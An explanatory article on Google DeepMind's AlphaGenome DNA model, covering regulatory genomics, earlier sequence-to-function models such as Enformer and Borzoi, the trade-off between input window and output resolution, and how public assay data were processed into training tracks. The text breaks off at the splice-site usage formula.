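# AlphaGenome: how it reads a million bases of DNA and predicts at single-base resolution

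## Predicting what DNA does from its sequence

AlphaGenome is a deep-learning model from Google DeepMind. It takes a stretch of human or mouse DNA up to 1,048,576 letters long and predicts the results of thousands of laboratory measurements along it, many of them letter by letter. Its main purpose is to estimate the effect of a mutation on how genes work. A preprint appeared in June 2025, and Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues published the full account, *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, in Nature in January 2026. A successor, AlphaGenome 2, came out on 11 November 2026 and is described by its developers, Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues, in *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*. It keeps the million-letter input and adds a second input, the tissue or kind of cell for which the user wants predictions.

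### Genes and the DNA around them

DNA has two strands, each made up of four kinds of base, A, C, G and T. A always pairs with T, and C with G, so the sequence of one strand determines the other. Biologists therefore measure length in base pairs (bp), kilobases (kb, a thousand bp) and megabases (Mb, a million bp). AlphaGenome's "1 Mb" is exactly 2^20, or 1,048,576 bp. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, of which about 2% code for proteins (Kohli and Avsec, 2026, *AlphaGenome Atlas*). A full-length input therefore covers about 1/2,900 of the genome.

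To use a gene, a cell copies it into RNA, starting at a position called the transcription start site (TSS). If the gene codes for a protein, the cell then reads the RNA three letters at a time, and each triplet specifies one building block of the protein. A table of these triplets is therefore enough to work out how a mutation in coding DNA changes the protein. No such table exists for non-coding DNA, which contains more than 98% of observed human genetic variation, according to Avsec and colleagues.

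Some of that non-coding DNA controls when, where and how strongly genes are active. A promoter is the stretch at the start of a gene where the copying machinery assembles. An enhancer raises a gene's activity from elsewhere, sometimes hundreds of kilobases away. Both work through transcription factors, proteins that recognise and bind to short DNA patterns called motifs.

Whether a transcription factor can reach its motif depends on how the DNA is packaged. In the cell nucleus, DNA winds around spools of eight histone proteins, 147 bp to a spool, forming chromatin. Klein and Hainer (2019) explain in *Genomic methods in profiling DNA accessibility and factor localization* that the spools keep other proteins off the DNA, so promoters and enhancers tend to lie in open, or accessible, regions. The histones also carry chemical tags called histone marks. H3K27ac and H3K4me1 usually sit on the spools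 on either side of an active promoter or enhancer, while others, such as H3K27me3, are associated with silenced regions. Chromatin also folds in three dimensions, which can bring an enhancer into contact with a promoter far away in the sequence.

Another process important to AlphaGenome is splicing, in which the cell cuts certain pieces (introns) out of the RNA copy of a gene and joins the rest (exons) end to end. It cuts at splice sites, and each join is called a splice junction. A small change in the DNA can disrupt splicing. In one person's artery tissue, for example, a four-letter deletion in the gene *DLG1* coincided with the loss of a whole exon from the RNA. Splicing errors can cause diseases including spinal muscular atrophy and some forms of cystic fibrosis (Avsec and Latysheva, 2025, *AlphaGenome*).

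### From an assay to a genome track

Laboratories have a separate test, or assay, for nearly every one of these features. A single model of them is feasible because most of the assays produce data in the same format, a number for each position along the genome.

RNA-seq measures how much RNA a sample of cells contains and which genes it came from. *RNA-seq data science* (Deshpande, Chhugani and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. The laboratory extracts the RNA, converts it into DNA, usually makes many copies of that DNA, and breaks it into short fragments. A sequencing machine then reads the letters of each fragment, up to 150 million fragments in a run. These "reads" come in no order and with no indication of where they came from, so software looks for the place in a reference genome that best matches each one. It then counts how many reads overlap each position, a number called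 the coverage.

A genome track is the series of coverage values along the genome for one assay in one tissue or cell type. At the edge of an exon in an active gene, ten neighbouring positions might hold the values 0, 0, 0, 0, 31, 33, 33, 34, 36 and 35 (invented figures). The jump from 0 to 31 marks the splice site. Some reads span a junction, so one part matches the end of one exon and the rest matches another exon, perhaps thousands of base pairs further on. These reads show which exons the cell joined, and counting them provides a measure of that junction.

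DNase-seq measures accessibility. DNase I is an enzyme that cuts DNA, and it cuts open chromatin far more readily than DNA that proteins shield. The laboratory treats cell nuclei with the enzyme, sequences fragments from the cut DNA and aligns them to the reference genome, and software counts the cuts at each base. A peak in the track marks open DNA, often a promoter or an enhancer. (Readers who consult Klein and Hainer will find the opposite convention, because the protocol they describe infers openness from the DNA that is missing after digestion. The tracks that AlphaGenome predicts record cleavage, according to Google DeepMind's *Model output metadata*, so high means open.)

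A track is an experimental measurement and can contain biases from the assay. DNase I cuts some short DNA sequences more readily than others, whatever the state of the chromatin, so part of the fine pattern in a DNase-seq track comes from the enzyme rather than the cell. A model trained to reproduce the track is likely to learn the enzyme's bias too. Avsec and colleagues list better correction of such assay bias among the tasks for future work.

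The first AlphaGenome predicts 11 kinds of measurement, or modalities, each with as many tracks as there are suitable data. For human DNA, it predicts 5,930 tracks in total, including 667 for RNA-seq and 305 for DNase-seq. For mouse DNA, it predicts 1,128. Unlike the other modalities, contact maps record how often two stretches of DNA lie close together in the nucleus, so each value belongs to a pair of places and the data form a grid.

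### What a sequence-to-function model learns

A sequence-to-function model takes DNA sequence as input and predicts the measurements that laboratories have made on that DNA. "Function" here refers loosely to these assay readings. During training, the model receives a stretch of the reference genome and predicts its tracks. The training program compares these predictions with the measured tracks and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the difference. As this is repeated over most of the genome, the model learns patterns that link sequence to readings, such as which motifs tend to go with open chromatin. Developers then test it on regions kept out of training.

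A liver cell and a nerve cell in the same body have practically the same DNA but use different genes, so cell type cannot be determined from the sequence alone. The first AlphaGenome therefore predicts every cell type's track at once, each as a separate output. From one input, it predicts how accessible the DNA is in liver tissue and in nerve tissue. AlphaGenome 2 instead takes the cell type as part of its input.

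DNA language models train on sequence alone, without laboratory readings. They learn to predict letters from the letters around them, much as a text model predicts words. Such a model can detect when a mutation puts an unlikely letter in a given place, which often hints that the change is harmful. By itself, it does not indicate which gene's activity changes, in which tissue, or whether that activity rises or falls. A sequence-to-function model can predict these effects, but only for the assays and cell types in its training data. Avsec and colleagues suggest building future versions of AlphaGenome on DNA language models, and using AlphaGenome to check the properties of new sequences that generative models produce.

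### Estimating the effect of a mutation in four steps

A trained model can make predictions for a sequence that no laboratory has measured. The Nature paper's main example is a mutation found in patients with T-cell acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, a blood cancer. The mutation replaces a single C in the reference genome with the letters ACG at one point on chromosome 1.

1. Take the reference sequence around the site, with the genes of interest inside the window, and run the model. This gives a full set of predicted tracks for the unmutated DNA.
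2. Edit the sequence, replacing the C with ACG, and change nothing else.
3. Run the model again on the edited sequence.
4. Compare the two sets of tracks, and condense the difference in each into a score (the method of condensing varies with the modality).

Here the comparison pointed to *TAL1*, a gene 7.5 kb away that can drive this cancer. In the tracks for a type of blood-forming cell, the closest match available, AlphaGenome predicted more *TAL1* RNA, more of the activating marks H3K27ac and H3K4me1 at the mutation, and less of two repressive marks near the start of the gene. The inserted letters create a motif for the transcription factor MYB. All this agrees with earlier laboratory work, which is reassuring, but Avsec and colleagues chose a mutation whose mechanism was already known. A single such case illustrates how the method works but is little evidence of how often it succeeds.

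Scoring one mutation across all modalities takes less than a second on a current graphics processor, while an experiment on one mutation can take a laboratory weeks. However, the scores predict only molecular effects, such as a rise in a gene's RNA. Whether such a change causes disease also depends on what the gene does, on development and on environment.

### Convolution, attention and the U-Net

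AlphaGenome's network combines three established building blocks.

A convolution slides a small pattern detector, called a filter, along the sequence and records how well the letters match at each position. For example, a filter for GATA, a motif that a family of transcription factors recognises, might give one point for each letter in the right place. On the sequence CCGATAG, its four possible positions score 1, 0, 4 and 0. Changing the T to a C lowers the 4 to 3. A real network has many filters, learns their weights from the data, and stacks layers of them so that later filters can detect arrangements of motifs.

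A convolution combines information only from neighbouring positions. Attention, the central operation of the transformer networks behind today's language models, lets every position draw information from every other. The network computes a weight for each pair of positions, and each position then receives a weighted mixture of information from the others. In principle, this allows the network's representation of a promoter to include information about an enhancer hundreds of kilobases away.

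A million-letter input has about 1.1 trillion pairs of letters, far too many to compute. Dividing the input into 8,192 bins of 128 letters leaves 67 million pairs of bins. A U-Net, a 2015 design first meant for medical images, gets around the problem by shrinking its input in stages, doing the heaviest computation on the short version, and then restoring the original length. Shrinking loses detail, so "skip connections" carry fine-grained information from each shrinking stage directly to the matching lengthening stage.

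### Input window and output resolution

The input window, or context, is the stretch of DNA that a model sees at once. The output resolution is the number of bases that one predicted value covers. Both are measured in base pairs, but they are independent. AlphaGenome uses the same 1 Mb window to produce 1,048,576 values for an RNA-seq track, at 1 bp each; 8,192 values for a histone-mark track, at 128 bp each; and a 512 by 512 grid for a contact map, in which each cell spans 2,048 bp per side.

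A model cannot predict the effect of a mutation outside its input window, however well it is trained. If an enhancer lies 300 kb from its gene, for example, and the model takes in only 200 kb centred on the gene, a mutation in the enhancer changes neither the input nor the prediction. Avsec and colleagues justify the choice of 1 Mb by noting that in 465 of 471 experimentally confirmed enhancer–gene pairs (99%), the enhancer lies within 1 Mb of the gene.

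Coarse output causes a different problem, because it can hide small changes that have large effects. Suppose a mutation extends an exon by four letters. Because four is not a multiple of three, every later triplet in the RNA shifts and the protein is garbled. In a 128-letter bin, this changes total RNA coverage by only about 3% of a full bin's coverage, which is easily lost in noise. At 1 bp resolution, it appears as four consecutive values rising from near zero to full coverage.

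Before AlphaGenome, developers mostly had to choose between long inputs and single-base output. Models with single-base output, such as SpliceAI, took inputs of 10 kb or less. Enformer and Borzoi took roughly 200 to 500 kb but gave only one value for every 128 and 32 bases, respectively. This was often because predicting a value at every base of a long input takes a great deal of memory and arithmetic.

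AlphaGenome's input length and output resolution don't measure its accuracy. A model can predict a value for every base and be wrong at most of them, and it can take in a million bases but rely on the few thousand nearest the gene. It is fairly simple to check the predicted values against measured tracks, but harder to tell whether the model uses distant sequence. AlphaGenome linked enhancers to genes more than 10 kb away better than Borzoi did, but it still underestimated the effect of very distant enhancers, and Avsec and colleagues list the influence of elements beyond 100 kb among the problems they have not solved.

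## Earlier models, 2015 to early 2025: long input or fine output

The choice between long input and single-base output emerged gradually from 2015 onwards, as some developers lengthened the input and others refined the output. The two groups overlapped. Žiga Avsec, first author of the AlphaGenome paper, was also first author of the papers on BPNet, which has single-base output, and Enformer, which has a long input.

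### Yes-or-no answers from a few hundred bases

DeepSEA (2015) turned genome tracks into yes-or-no labels. Standard software had already reduced each track to "peaks", regions where the signal stands clearly above the background. DeepSEA divided the genome into 200 bp bins and labelled a bin positive for an assay if a peak covered more than half of it. The network took the bin plus 400 bp on either side, 1,000 bp in all, and returned 919 probabilities: 690 for transcription factor binding, 125 for DNase-seq and 104 for histone marks. Widening the input to 1,000 bp substantially improved the predictions.

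*Basset* (2016) describes a model that predicts only accessibility. It takes 600 bp and gives the probability that the site is open in each of 164 cell types. Basset averaged an AUC of 0.895, against 0.780 for the best earlier method. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen open site above a randomly chosen closed one, so guessing gives 0.5. This score overstates how well Basset worked in practice, because closed sites far outnumber open ones. With the threshold set so that a fifth of its positive calls were wrong, Basset found only 20% to 35% of the open sites.

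Both models could score a mutation by comparing predictions with and without it, as AlphaGenome does now. But each made only one prediction per assay for the whole window, which was too short to include an enhancer even 1 kb away. They largely could not predict gene expression.

### Basenji: read counts over 131 kb

Kelley, Reshef and colleagues (2018) introduced Basenji in *Sequential regulatory activity prediction across chromosomes with convolutional neural networks*. The model takes 131,072 bp of DNA and predicts the number of sequencing reads in each 128 bp bin, for 4,229 tracks. Read counts preserve the strength of a signal, which a yes-or-no label discards. This mattered most for the 973 tracks from CAGE, an assay that captures the front end of RNA molecules and so measures how much RNA starts at each TSS.

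Basenji shortens the sequence to 1,024 positions, one per bin, then spreads information between them with dilated convolutions, whose filters skip positions. A filter of width three might combine a bin with its immediate neighbours in one layer, with the bins two away in the next, and with those four away in the layer after that. If the spacing doubles from 1 to 64 over seven layers, information can travel 127 bins, or about 16 kb, in each direction. Kelley and colleagues trained versions with one to seven dilated layers, and accuracy on unseen DNA rose for every type of data as the reach increased.

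A model can therefore take a long input without being able to combine information across all of it. The successor, Basenji2, described in *Cross-species regulatory sequence activity prediction*, also takes 131 kb, but by one estimate each of its predictions can use only sequence up to 20 kb away. The rest of the input is used for predictions in other bins.

### Single-base output from short inputs

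A splice site is an exact boundary, and a 128 bp bin can contain an entire exon. SpliceAI, which Jaganathan and colleagues published in 2019, therefore predicts the probability that each base marks the start of an intron, the end of one, or neither, using about 10 kb of surrounding sequence. It is often used to find mutations that create a new splice site. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving computational paradigms for noncoding variant pathogenicity prediction*, note that RNA-seq data often confirm the variants with high scores. However, SpliceAI does not predict which two sites the cell will join, or how that choice differs between tissues.

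*Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax* (Avsec, Weilert and colleagues, 2021) introduced BPNet, which predicts transcription factor binding base by base. This resolution is useful because a bound protein leaves a characteristic pattern of reads around its motif, often only tens of bases wide. A later version, used in *An updated compendium and reevaluation of the evidence for nuclear transcription factor*, takes 2,114 bp of sequence and predicts reads across the central 1,000. It predicts the total number of reads separately from their distribution over the 1,000 positions, so it can get the shape of the signal at a binding site right while misjudging its strength, or the reverse.

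Short inputs were reasonable for data like these. Linder, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) point out in *Predicting RNA-seq coverage from DNA sequence as a unifying model* that a read from a binding or accessibility assay reflects an event where it aligns, so 500 to 2,000 bp of sequence is usually enough for an accurate prediction.

### Enformer and Orca: longer inputs, coarse output

Avsec, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Effective gene expression prediction from sequence by integrating long-range interactions*, replaced Basenji2's dilated convolutions with attention. Their model, Enformer, takes 196,608 bp of DNA as input. It applies seven rounds of convolution, halving the sequence length after each, which leaves 1,536 positions of 128 bp. Eleven transformer blocks then pass information between all positions. The network discards 320 positions at each end, which have context on only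 one side, and predicts 5,313 human tracks at the remaining 896.

Enformer extended the reach from 20 kb to 100 kb on either side of a transcription start site (TSS). Its developers estimated that this raised the share of known enhancer–gene pairs within reach from 47% to 84%. On genes kept out of training, the correlation between predicted and measured CAGE expression rose from 0.81 for Basenji2 to 0.85 for Enformer (1 is perfect agreement). Repeats of the same experiment correlate at about 0.94, so Enformer closed roughly a third of the gap between Basenji2 and that level.

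Enformer's improvement over Basenji2 may not have come from attention alone, because Enformer also had a longer input and twice as many channels, the numbers that represent each position. Avsec, Agarwal and colleagues therefore retrained smaller models that differed only in how they passed information along the sequence. Attention outperformed dilated convolutions at every model size and amount of training data they tried, and limiting attention to Basenji2's reach greatly reduced accuracy. This is fairly good evidence that attention helped, although Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* that uneven tuning often distorts comparisons between architectures. In some settings, well-tuned convolutional networks have matched transformers.

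Orca, which Jian Zhou published in 2022, predicts contact maps. It takes 1 Mb of sequence and produces a 250-by-250 map in bins of 4 kb. Orca therefore used a megabase input before AlphaGenome did, but it predicted only one kind of measurement, at a resolution far coarser than a single base.

### Why length and resolution competed

Attention computes a weight for every pair of positions, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of positions. Enformer's 1,536 positions make 2.4 million pairs. At single-base resolution, the same window would make 39 billion. A full megabase of input makes 67 million pairs when divided into 128 bp bins, and 1.1 trillion at single-base resolution.

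At two bytes per weight, one grid of weights needs 134 megabytes with bins and 2.2 terabytes at single-base resolution. Enformer computes eight such grids in every transformer block. Optimised software can avoid storing a whole grid at once, but it still has to do the arithmetic. Avsec, Agarwal and colleagues judged finer bins for Enformer "intractable on currently available hardware".

Even when attention is restricted to the shortened sequence, as in a U-Net, the layers that work at single-base resolution need a lot of memory, because each has to hold a list of numbers for every base. With 768 channels, one layer's output for the full megabase takes 1,048,576 × 768 × 2 bytes, or about 1.6 gigabytes. In 128 bp bins, it takes 12.6 megabytes. Training adds to the problem because the program works backwards through the network to adjust it and needs the outputs of earlier layers again. It must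 either keep them all in memory or compute them a second time. The outputs of 25 single-base layers would alone fill a processor with 40 gigabytes of memory. For comparison, a layer of the later BPNet, with 64 channels over 2,114 bases, would need about 0.3 megabytes.

The predictions also take up space. Enformer predicts 5,313 tracks in each of 896 bins, or 4.8 million values per input. Predicting every track at each base over the same region would produce 609 million values, and each would have to be compared with a measured value during training.

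Memory and arithmetic were the main obstacles to finer output. Avsec, Agarwal and colleagues also chose 128 bp bins because that is roughly the length of a regulatory element containing several motifs. They expected finer bins to help only where the data supported them.

### Borzoi's compromise

Predicting RNA-seq data made the conflict between long input and fine output hard to avoid. A model needs long input because a read from the far end of a long gene can lie hundreds of kilobases from the promoter that determines how many such reads there are. It also needs fine output because many exons are shorter than 128 bp. Linder and colleagues chose 524,288 bp of input and 32 bp bins for their model, Borzoi, and acknowledged that they were trading some resolution for length.

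Borzoi starts much like Enformer, with convolutions that shorten the sequence to 128 bp positions and attention between those positions. It then restores some of the resolution with a U-Net, in two rounds:

1. Copy each position's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, so that one 128 bp position becomes two of 64 bp.
2. Add the 64 bp embeddings that the early convolutions had already computed, which still contain the local detail.
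3. Apply a convolution of width three to blend neighbouring positions.
4. Repeat the process to get from 64 bp to 32 bp.

Borzoi's attention at 128 bp covered 4,096 positions and 17 million pairs. At 32 bp, it would have covered 16,384 positions and 268 million pairs. Across the model's eight transformer blocks, with eight grids in each, the attention weights alone would have taken up about 34 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, instead of about 2 gigabytes. Even at 128 bp, and with three fewer transformer blocks than Enformer, training on a single sequence used all 40 gigabytes of memory on a standard processor. Each of the four copies of the model took about 25 days to train on two processors.

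On unseen DNA, the predictions of one copy of Borzoi correlated with measured RNA-seq coverage at 0.74 on average. For each gene's total expression, the averaged predictions of all four copies reached a correlation of 0.87. This correlation fell to 0.58 when Linder and colleagues subtracted each gene's average across samples, leaving only the differences between tissues and cell types. Borzoi also missed most differences in how tissues splice the same gene, and tended to predict the average pattern instead. Its developers hoped future work would bring more efficient attention, megabase inputs and finer output.

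| Model | Year | Input | Bases per predicted value | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSEA | 2015 | 1,000 bp | 200 (yes or no) | Binding, accessibility, histone marks |
| Basset | 2016 | 600 bp | 600 (yes or no) | Accessibility |
| Basenji | 2018 | 131,072 bp | 128 | Accessibility, histone marks, CAGE |
| SpliceAI | 2019 | about 10 kb | 1 | Splice sites |
| BPNet | 2021 | 2,114 bp (later version) | 1 | Transcription factor binding |
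| Enformer | 2021 | 196,608 bp | 128 | Binding, accessibility, histone marks, CAGE |
| Orca | 2022 | 1 Mb | 4,000 on each side of a grid cell | Contact maps |
| Borzoi | 2025 | 524,288 bp | 32 | RNA-seq and Enformer's four kinds of data |

### One assay or many

The table also shows a second trade-off, between specialist and generalist models, which Avsec and colleagues describe alongside the first in the AlphaGenome paper. SpliceAI, BPNet and Orca each specialize in one kind of measurement, while DeepSEA, Basenji, Enformer and Borzoi each use one shared network to predict several kinds.

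A shared network that learns to recognise a motif from DNase-seq tracks can also use it to predict RNA-seq. Linder and colleagues tested this by training reduced versions of Borzoi on different selections of data. Versions trained on both accessibility and RNA-seq data consistently made better predictions on unseen DNA than those trained on RNA-seq alone, and they agreed better with experiments that link enhancers to genes.

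A shared network can also miss features specific to one assay or cell type. Nagai and colleagues explain that many regulatory features are common to nearly all cells, so a network that learns those well quickly reduces its total error. It may never properly learn the features that distinguish two closely related cell types, and an average score over thousands of tracks will barely reflect this failure. Specialist models, by contrast, often do well on data like their training data but worse when conditions change.

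Linder and colleagues directly compared Borzoi with Pangolin, a specialist splicing model related to SpliceAI, at distinguishing genetic variants that probably alter splicing from matched variants that probably do not. They used a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a model finds more true cases with fewer false alarms. Pangolin scored 0.01 higher on all variants within 10 kb of a splice site, but Borzoi scored 0.02 higher on those within 200 bp. Averaging the two models' rankings worked better than either alone, so each had evidently learned something the other had not.

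Researchers studying a single non-coding mutation can't know in advance whether it will affect splicing, accessibility or folding, so a thorough search meant running several models with different windows and scores that were hard to compare. Enformer and Borzoi made many of the needed predictions, but neither predicted contact maps or splice junctions.

### Did the long inputs help?

Enformer's 196 kb window made it possible to use distant enhancers. Karollus, Mauermeier and Gagneur (2023), in *Current sequence-based models capture gene expression determinants in promoters*, tested how far it actually did so. (Karollus is also among the authors of the AlphaGenome paper.)

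One test of Enformer masked all of the input except a window around each gene's TSS. With a window of 1,001 bp, about 0.5% of the full input, Enformer explained about two-thirds as much of the variation in expression as it did with the full input. Widening the window to about 40 kb helped considerably. The outermost two-thirds of the sequence added only about 1% of the total.

This partly reflects real biology, since most strong regulators lie near their genes. But the outer two-thirds still contained about 25% of the enhancers confirmed by experiment and about 20% of the known eQTLs (genetic variants statistically associated with a gene's expression level). Both shares are much larger than 1%, though they are not strictly comparable with it.

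A more direct test used enhancers that laboratories had switched off with CRISPR interference, a technique that silences a chosen stretch of DNA in living cells. Karollus and colleagues imitated this by shuffling the letters of each enhancer and averaging Enformer's predictions over 25 shuffles. For 522 confirmed enhancers, the median measured change in expression was about 20%, while Enformer's median prediction was about 4%. The experiments detect large effects more easily than small ones, which probably inflates the measured figure somewhat but is unlikely to explain a fivefold gap. The predicted effects also fell too quickly with distance. When the researchers moved confirmed enhancers along the sequence, the median predicted effect was 16% at 3 kb from the TSS, 10% at about 10 kb, and 1% at the edge of the window.

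Avsec, Agarwal and colleagues had used data from the same enhancer experiments to show that Enformer identified confirmed enhancers about as well as a leading method that relies on laboratory measurements. The two findings are compatible because a model can rank the right enhancer above its neighbours while predicting far too small an effect for all of them, which is roughly what Karollus and colleagues found Enformer did. Ranking is enough for choosing which enhancer to study next, but not for estimating the effect of a mutation in it.

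They proposed that distant enhancers are hard to learn from one genome. Sequences that look like enhancers are spread evenly around a typical gene, while those that act on it cluster nearby. At greater distances, there are therefore more false candidates for each true one, and ignoring them all becomes fairly safe for a model. A longer window does not solve this problem, and they expected progress to require new kinds of data. The independent tests of 2026 address whether AlphaGenome does better.

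### Differences between people

Two further studies in 2023 tested whether these models could predict how the same gene's activity differs between people, which is much harder than predicting differences between genes. Suppose one gene produces about 1,000 units of RNA in everybody and another about 10. A model that has learned only those two averages will perform very well in a comparison across genes, but it cannot explain why one person has 900 units of the first gene's RNA and another has 1,100.

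*Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models* (2023) tested Enformer, Basenji2 and two other models on 421 people from the Geuvadis dataset, which pairs genome sequences with RNA-seq from white blood cells grown in the laboratory. The researchers gave the models each person's own sequence around a gene's TSS. For Enformer and Basenji2, they averaged the CAGE prediction for the best-matching cell line over ten bins, then compared predicted with measured expression across people, one gene at a time. The models explained little of the variation and often got the direction wrong, predicting higher expression for people who had lower expression.

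Sasse, Ng and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test with genomes and brain-tissue RNA from 839 people and found the same problem with direction. This is a serious problem for interpreting mutations because a prediction with the wrong sign suggests the opposite mechanism, whereas one that is too small may still point to the right gene and the right kind of change.

The training data probably account for part of this. All these models learned from reference genomes, which gave them thousands of different genes but never two people's versions of the same gene. Linder and colleagues suggested training later models on individuals' genomes and RNA-seq from the same people as well.

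## The public datasets used for training

Like Enformer and Borzoi, AlphaGenome was trained on one reference genome per species and on measurements that public research projects had already released, and its developers ran no new experiments. Avsec and Latysheva describe in the June 2025 preprint how they selected and processed these data, and Avsec and colleagues report the same track totals in the Nature paper.

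### Four projects and two reference genomes

More than half of the human tracks come from ENCODE, the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements, a consortium set up to find out what the non-coding genome does. It supplied data from several assays:

- RNA-seq.
- PRO-cap, which captures the front ends of RNA molecules while the cell is still making them.
- DNase-seq, and ATAC-seq, which also measures accessibility but uses an enzyme called Tn5.
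- ChIP-seq, which uses an antibody to pull out the DNA attached to a chosen transcription factor or histone mark.

GTEx, the Genotype-Tissue Expression project, supplied more RNA-seq data, all from human tissues. In the Broad Institute's *How massive datasets generated at Broad are powering the latest AI models*, GTEx director Kristin Ardlie explains that geneticists had found many variants associated with disease, but most lay in DNA whose function nobody knew. GTEx set out to measure whether such variants change gene expression, which required the donors' DNA sequences as well as their RNA. AlphaGenome's training uses only GTEx's RNA data.

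The CAGE data come from the FANTOM5 consortium. The contact maps come from the 4D Nucleome project, which collects Hi-C and Micro-C results. These assays join pieces of DNA that lie close together in the nucleus, sequence the joined pieces, and count how often each pair occurs.

The DNA sequences come from the standard reference genomes, hg38 for human and mm10 for mouse. When an input window runs past the end of a chromosome, the program fills the gap with the letter N, for an unknown base.

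| Modality | Source | Human tracks | Mouse tracks | Bases per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNA-seq | ENCODE, GTEx | 667 | 173 | 1 |
| CAGE | FANTOM5 | 546 | 188 | 1 |
| PRO-cap | ENCODE | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| DNase-seq | ENCODE | 305 | 67 | 1 |
| ATAC-seq | ENCODE | 167 | 18 | 1 |
| Histone marks (ChIP-seq) | ENCODE | 1,116 | 183 | 128 |
| Transcription factor binding (ChIP-seq) | ENCODE | 1,617 | 127 | 128 |
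| Splice sites | ENCODE, GTEx | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Splice site usage | ENCODE, GTEx | 734 | 180 | 1 |
| Splice junctions | ENCODE, GTEx | 734 | 180 | 1 |
| Contact maps | 4D Nucleome | 28 | 8 | 2,048 on each side of a grid cell |
| **Total** | | **5,930** | **1,128** | |

The number of tracks is larger than the number of tissues and cell types. The 667 human RNA-seq tracks cover 285 of them, according to Google DeepMind, partly because many samples have a separate track for each DNA strand. (Anyone who counts the tracks in the software will find 5,563 for human DNA. Google DeepMind's *Navigating data ontologies* lists 367 rows for splice junctions, because one row there covers both strands.)

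Coverage is also uneven. The two kinds of ChIP-seq account for 46% of the human tracks, while PRO-cap covers six cell types and the contact maps cover 12. The blood-forming cells in the *TAL1* example have no contact map, so Avsec and colleagues averaged the contact-map scores for the *TAL1* mutations across other tissues.

### From aligned reads to a DNase-seq track

For DNase-seq, the developers started from ENCODE's aligned reads and built the tracks themselves, in five steps.

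1. **Filter the experiments.** ENCODE attaches quality flags to each experiment. Any flag marked "error" rules an experiment out, as do some lesser ones, such as those for too few reads or for replicates that disagree. At least 10% of the reads must also fall within peaks, and reads must be at least 36 bases long.
2. **Count the cuts.** Each read begins where DNase I cut the DNA. The software therefore counts how many reads begin at each base and ignores the rest of the read.
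3. **Align the two strands.** Suppose the enzyme cuts between bases 100 and 101. A forward-strand read from the piece on the right begins at base 101, while a reverse-strand read from the piece on the left begins at base 100 and runs the other way. The software moves every reverse-strand start by +1, so that both reads count at base 101.
4. **Average by tissue or cell type.** Different laboratories may label the same tissue differently, so the developers gave each sample a standard code, such as UBERON:0001114 for liver. They then averaged all the DNase-seq experiments with the same code, base by base.
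5. **Scale the total.** The software multiplies the averaged track by a constant so that its values add up to 100 million over the whole genome.

In an invented example, one liver experiment has 60 million cuts in total and another has 20 million. At one base, the first has 6 cuts and the second has 4, so the average is 5. The averaged track has a total of 40 million cuts. Scaling that total to 100 million multiplies every value by 2.5, so the final value at this base is 12.5.

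The order of the last two steps affects the result. If the developers had scaled each experiment first, the two values would have been 10 and 20, with an average of 15. Averaging first gives more weight to experiments with more reads, which are usually less noisy. For RNA-seq and CAGE, the developers scaled each sample before averaging, so every sample in a group counts equally.

ENCODE also offers processed signal files for DNase-seq and ATAC-seq, which give a p-value or fold change showing how far the signal around a position exceeds the background. Avsec and Latysheva avoided these files because they can obscure single-base detail. Producing them typically involves spreading each read over neighbouring bases, which would blur the pattern the model is supposed to learn.

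Starting from the reads also made the strand shift possible. Without the shift, DNase I's bias towards certain short sequences would appear at slightly different positions on the two strands. Aligning these positions makes the bias easier to separate from real differences in accessibility, though it does not remove the bias. ATAC-seq reads go through the same process with shifts of +4 and −4, because Tn5 cuts the two strands a few bases apart.

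### The other coverage tracks

Finished files were adequate for the remaining ENCODE assays. For ChIP-seq, the developers used the fold change over a control experiment. Losing single-base detail matters less for this assay because AlphaGenome predicts it only in 128 bp bins. A fold change is already relative to a control, so these tracks needed no scaling to a common total.

The quality rule for ChIP-seq was looser than for DNase-seq. An experiment qualified if its ENCODE flags were acceptable or if its share of reads in peaks exceeded 1% for transcription factors or 6% for histone marks. This kept experiments with a strong signal that might otherwise have failed only because of one poor replicate.

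The developers corrected the RNA-seq data for read length, because a 150-base read adds three times as much coverage to a track as a 50-base read. They rescaled each ENCODE file to the equivalent of 1 million 100-base reads, which again gives a total of 100 million. CAGE and PRO-cap tracks have the same total.

AlphaGenome was trained on GTEx data from every individual whose sample had passed the project's quality checks for eQTL analysis, whereas Borzoi's developers had picked a few representative individuals per tissue. The larger group gives a more stable average for each tissue.

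When several ENCODE RNA-seq or ChIP-seq experiments covered the same tissue or cell type, they were ranked to decide which to keep. Experiments with fewer quality warnings ranked higher. The next preference was for tissues and cells taken directly from the body over those grown or differentiated in the laboratory, and for adult samples over embryonic ones.

### Deriving splicing targets from RNA-seq reads

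All three splicing modalities come from the same RNA-seq samples as the coverage tracks. The developers realigned the reads with STAR, a program that can match two parts of one read to different exons. They allowed introns of 20 to 1,000,000 bases, and accepted a previously unknown junction only if a read extended at least 8 bases on each side of it.

They then discarded weakly supported junctions. A GTEx junction had to have more than one read at the 90th percentile of samples, so roughly a tenth of the samples had to show it more than once. There also had to be enough reads for competing junctions at the same splice sites. They kept human ENCODE junctions only if these were also in the filtered GTEx set. This filtering removes many alignment errors, but because GTEx samples come from adult donors, it probably also removes some real junctions, such as those that cells use only in the embryo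 or in one cancer cell line.

Consider a gene with three exons, in which the cell sometimes skips exon 2. Splice sites come in two types: a donor, where an intron starts, and an acceptor, where it ends. Suppose 68 reads in one tissue cross a junction in this gene:

| | Acceptor at the start of exon 2 | Acceptor at the start of exon 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Donor at the end of exon 1** | 30 | 10 |
| **Donor at the end of exon 2** | 0 | 28 |

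**Splice junctions.** The target for junctions is a grid with a row for each donor and a column for each acceptor. There is one grid for each strand and each tissue or cell type. Before training, the software scales every sample to 1 million junction reads, caps the most extreme counts in each tissue, and divides by the mean of the nonzero counts. A grid can hold at most 512 donors and 512 acceptors. If a window contains more splice sites than the grid can hold, the training program takes junctions from a narrower stretch, but the model still receives the full megabase of DNA.

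**Splice site usage.** This is the share of relevant reads that use a given site:

usage = reads using the site / (reads using the site + reads skipping it)

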